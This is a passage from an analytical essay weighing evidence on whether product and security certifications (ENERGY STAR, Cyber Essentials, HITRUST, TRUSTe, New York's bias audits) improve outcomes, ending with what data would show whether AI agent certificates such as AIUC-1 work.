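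The table compares failure rates before, around and after the switch. The 2012 figure comes from Contracting Business's *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013), and the 2023 figure from EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). The second row describes a pilot programme that DOE began in 2010 (DOE, 2012).

| When | What the laboratories tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 120 units of home and office electronics | 2% |
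| Pilot begun in 2010 | 239 models of household appliances | 10% referred to EPA |
| 2012 | Models from all categories | 7% |
| 2023 | 1,218 models from all categories | 6% |

These figures aren't good evidence that labelled products were better when nobody tested them, because the products differ and EPA has revised many of its standards. EPA can also nominate up to half of the models for retesting, according to ENERGY STAR. If it nominates the ones it suspects, the failure rate in these tests will be higher than the rate among all labelled products. DOE's pilot was more lenient, since DOE took no further action if the first unit of a model missed the standard by 5% or less.

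Comparing the same type of product is fairer. In the pilot, DOE referred 13 of 77 room air conditioner models (17%) to EPA. In 2023, certifiers tested 20 models and EPA disqualified none. If 17% of models were still failing, the chance of finding no failures in 20 tests would be about 2.5%, which suggests a real improvement. However, air conditioners were among the worst products in the pilot, so part of their bad result may have been luck. Washing machines failed at about the same rate in both periods (2 of 39 models in the pilot and 1 of 19 in 2023).

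Lighting also complied far less often in 2023 than the overall rate of 94% suggests. Lights made up about 130 of the 1,218 models tested but 45 of the 74 that EPA disqualified. Among all other products, certifiers tested nearly 1,100 models and EPA disqualified 29. Some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year, so these numbers don't give exact failure rates.

In 2013 EPA began to require extra tests of compact fluorescent bulbs from suppliers whose bulbs had failed, and ENERGY STAR reports that the disqualification rate for these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully". Disqualifications of lighting products fell from 277 in 2012 to 96 in 2014, according to *ENERGY STAR Disqualifications on the Rise* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The extra tests may have contributed to this fall, but the number of disqualifications also depends on how many products certifiers tested and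 how strict EPA was. Disqualifications of other products more than tripled in 2015, and the law firm suspects a change in enforcement.

The evidence that testing made manufacturers build better products is therefore weak, but there is strong evidence that it removes bad products from the list. In 2023, 74 models lost the label after laboratories measured them, and a review of the manufacturers' own figures would probably have missed most of these models.

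### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certificate for basic protection against online attacks. Organisations need firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls, but an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

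The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Of the certificate users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But when asked how far they would have put the controls in place without the scheme, they gave average scores of 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If those answers are accurate, certification changed rather little. The researchers suspect that some respondents overestimated what they would have done, which is plausible, since few people like to admit that they would have neglected security.

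The survey can't settle whether certified organisations do better because it didn't measure attacks. Pye Tait Consulting explains that successful attacks can be rare and that organisations may not want to disclose them. The researchers also couldn't match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their own clients, so satisfied clients may have been more likely to answer.

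Insurance claims are better evidence than opinions because they record events. Pye Tait Consulting cites a government finding, based on 2022 data, that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In a speech later reproduced in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister put the figure at 92% and said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

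"Prove" is too strong. Comparing only holders of the same policy removes one difference between the groups but leaves differences in size, industry and carefulness. Certified organisations also get some insurance bundled with the certificate. If that cover is in the data, an organisation that forgets it has the cover won't claim after an attack, and will look as if it was never attacked. Readers also can't tell from a percentage alone whether it is based on 12 claims or 1,200.

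Still, selection could explain all of a 92% reduction only if the organisations that sought certificates were already about 12 times less likely to claim than the others. That is possible, but some real effect seems more likely. Selection may even hide part of the benefit, because about 31% of large businesses have the certificate, compared with only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff, and attackers may well find large businesses more attractive.

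The government could learn more from data that probably already exist. In the survey, 35% of users said their main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it. Since these organisations got certified to meet a requirement rather than because they were unusually careful, their insurance claims would be better evidence of the certificate's effect than those of volunteers. Insurers could also compare claims from holders of the basic certificate and Cyber Essentials Plus. Both require the same controls, so a difference between similar organisations would show roughly what testing adds to a verified questionnaire.

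### HITRUST's breach rates

HITRUST, the US security certifier, reports that 99.41% of its certified environments had no security breach in 2024. Its latest figure is 99.62%. HITRUST's *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026) describes the programme's outcomes as "statistically proven".

HITRUST compares these rates with a survey by the insurer Munich Re in which more than 40% of organisations said they had experienced a breach. The survey figure is about 100 times higher, but the two count different things. HITRUST's rates cover only the certified *environment*, the part of an organisation's systems that the certificate covers, while survey respondents probably thought of the whole organisation.

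Suppose each organisation has 20 environments, each with a 2.5% chance of a breach in a year. About 40% of organisations would then have at least one breach a year. The fair comparison would be 2.5% against HITRUST's 0.4%, a factor of about six. If survey respondents were also counting breaches over the last three years, an annual chance of only 0.85% per environment would produce the same 40%. Certified environments would then have about half the breach rate of the others, and selection could easily explain that difference.

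According to HITRUST, the 2024 breach rate is based on what certified organisations reported. An organisation can lose its r2 certificate over a breach that the law requires it to disclose, so it has a reason not to report borderline cases. HITRUST may well have certified some very secure organisations, but we can't tell from its figures how much certification contributed to their security. A comparison with similar environments that applied for certification and failed would be much more informative.

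### When the worst applicants want the certificate most

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A dishonest website gains more from a trust badge than a famous shop, which customers already trust. If the certifier checks little, the badge costs both of them about the same, so dishonest sites will apply more often, which economists call *adverse selection*.

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were less trustworthy on average than those without one. The study used safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor to judge more than 500,000 popular sites. Among TRUSTe's sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained among complex commercial sites, so it wasn't simply because TRUSTe's clients did riskier kinds of business than the average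 website.

Edelman discloses a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. SiteAdvisor also judged general safety, while TRUSTe's standards covered privacy, so a site could meet one and fail the other. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first.

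TRUSTe's reply and Edelman's finding can both be true. Certification may have improved every site that got the seal, but the sites that applied may have been so much worse beforehand that they were still worse than uncertified sites afterwards. In that case, visitors who took the seal as a good sign would have been misled, even though the programme had a positive effect.

Strict testing can reverse this kind of selection by making the certificate more expensive for bad applicants than for good ones. A vendor whose refund agent is fooled by 15% of malicious emails would have to pay for repairs and retests, while a vendor with a robust agent would pass on the first attempt. If the tests are easy, both vendors pay the same fee, but the weaker one has more to gain from the certificate because it can't win customers by showing them its results.

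### Bias audits in New York

The closest thing to evidence on outcomes for AI comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. They must publish the results and notify candidates. The audits do not lead to a certificate, and the law sets no pass mark.

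The main result is an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some employers don't use such tools, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law applies to their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that hasn't posted an audit is breaking the law.

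Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.6 could also decide that the law didn't cover its tool and publish nothing. The same problem affects AI certificates whenever vendors choose which test results to release.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency particularly struggled when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that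 the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Both studies examined only whether employers complied. After more than three years of compulsory audits, it is still unclear whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly than unaudited ones.

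### The missing evidence on AI certificates

No published study appears to link an AI certificate to incidents, insurance claims or failures in use. AIUC-1 launched only in 2025, so there has been little time for one. According to HITRUST figures reported in TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*, HITRUST's AI certificate covered more than 97% of the AI attack techniques seen in the first quarter of 2026. The figure doesn't measure how well certified systems resist those techniques. Prompt injection, for example, can count as covered if a requirement addresses it, even if one malicious email in ten still gets through.

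Better evidence would require certifiers, vendors and insurers to publish data that they mostly keep to themselves.

| Who | What to publish | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | All applications, including failures and withdrawals | Whether better or worse vendors apply |
| Certifier | Test results by type of failure, with dates and versions | Whether good scores predict good behaviour in use |
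| Vendor | Error rates in random samples of live conversations, before and after certification, graded by outsiders | Whether agents improve |
| Insurer | Numbers of policies, claims and payouts for certified and uncertified agents, by use and size of customer | Whether certified agents cause fewer losses |

Totals for groups of vendors would be enough for most of this, so nobody would have to reveal an individual client's losses. Everyone would have to use the same definition of a failure and report how many conversations the agents handled.

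AIUC is well placed to start, because it has test results and sells insurance. If it insures only certified agents, its data will contain no uncertified agents for comparison. It could still check whether agents that did better in the tests had fewer claims.

Researchers should also choose an outcome that happens often enough to measure. Suppose 2% of uncertified vendors have a serious incident each year and certification halves that rate. A study would need about 2,300 vendors in each group to detect the difference, using the same formula that gives the number of tests needed to detect a change. That is probably far more vendors than will hold an AIUC-1 certificate any time soon.

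A study of everyday errors would need far fewer vendors. If vendors' error rates typically differ from the average by about one percentage point, and certification lowers them by half a point, about 63 vendors in each group would be enough, as long as graders read enough conversations to measure each vendor's rate accurately. The study would show whether the shop can expect fewer wrong refunds, but not whether certification prevents disasters. A certifier with more applicants than it can test at once could easily run the lottery, since some of them have to wait anyway.
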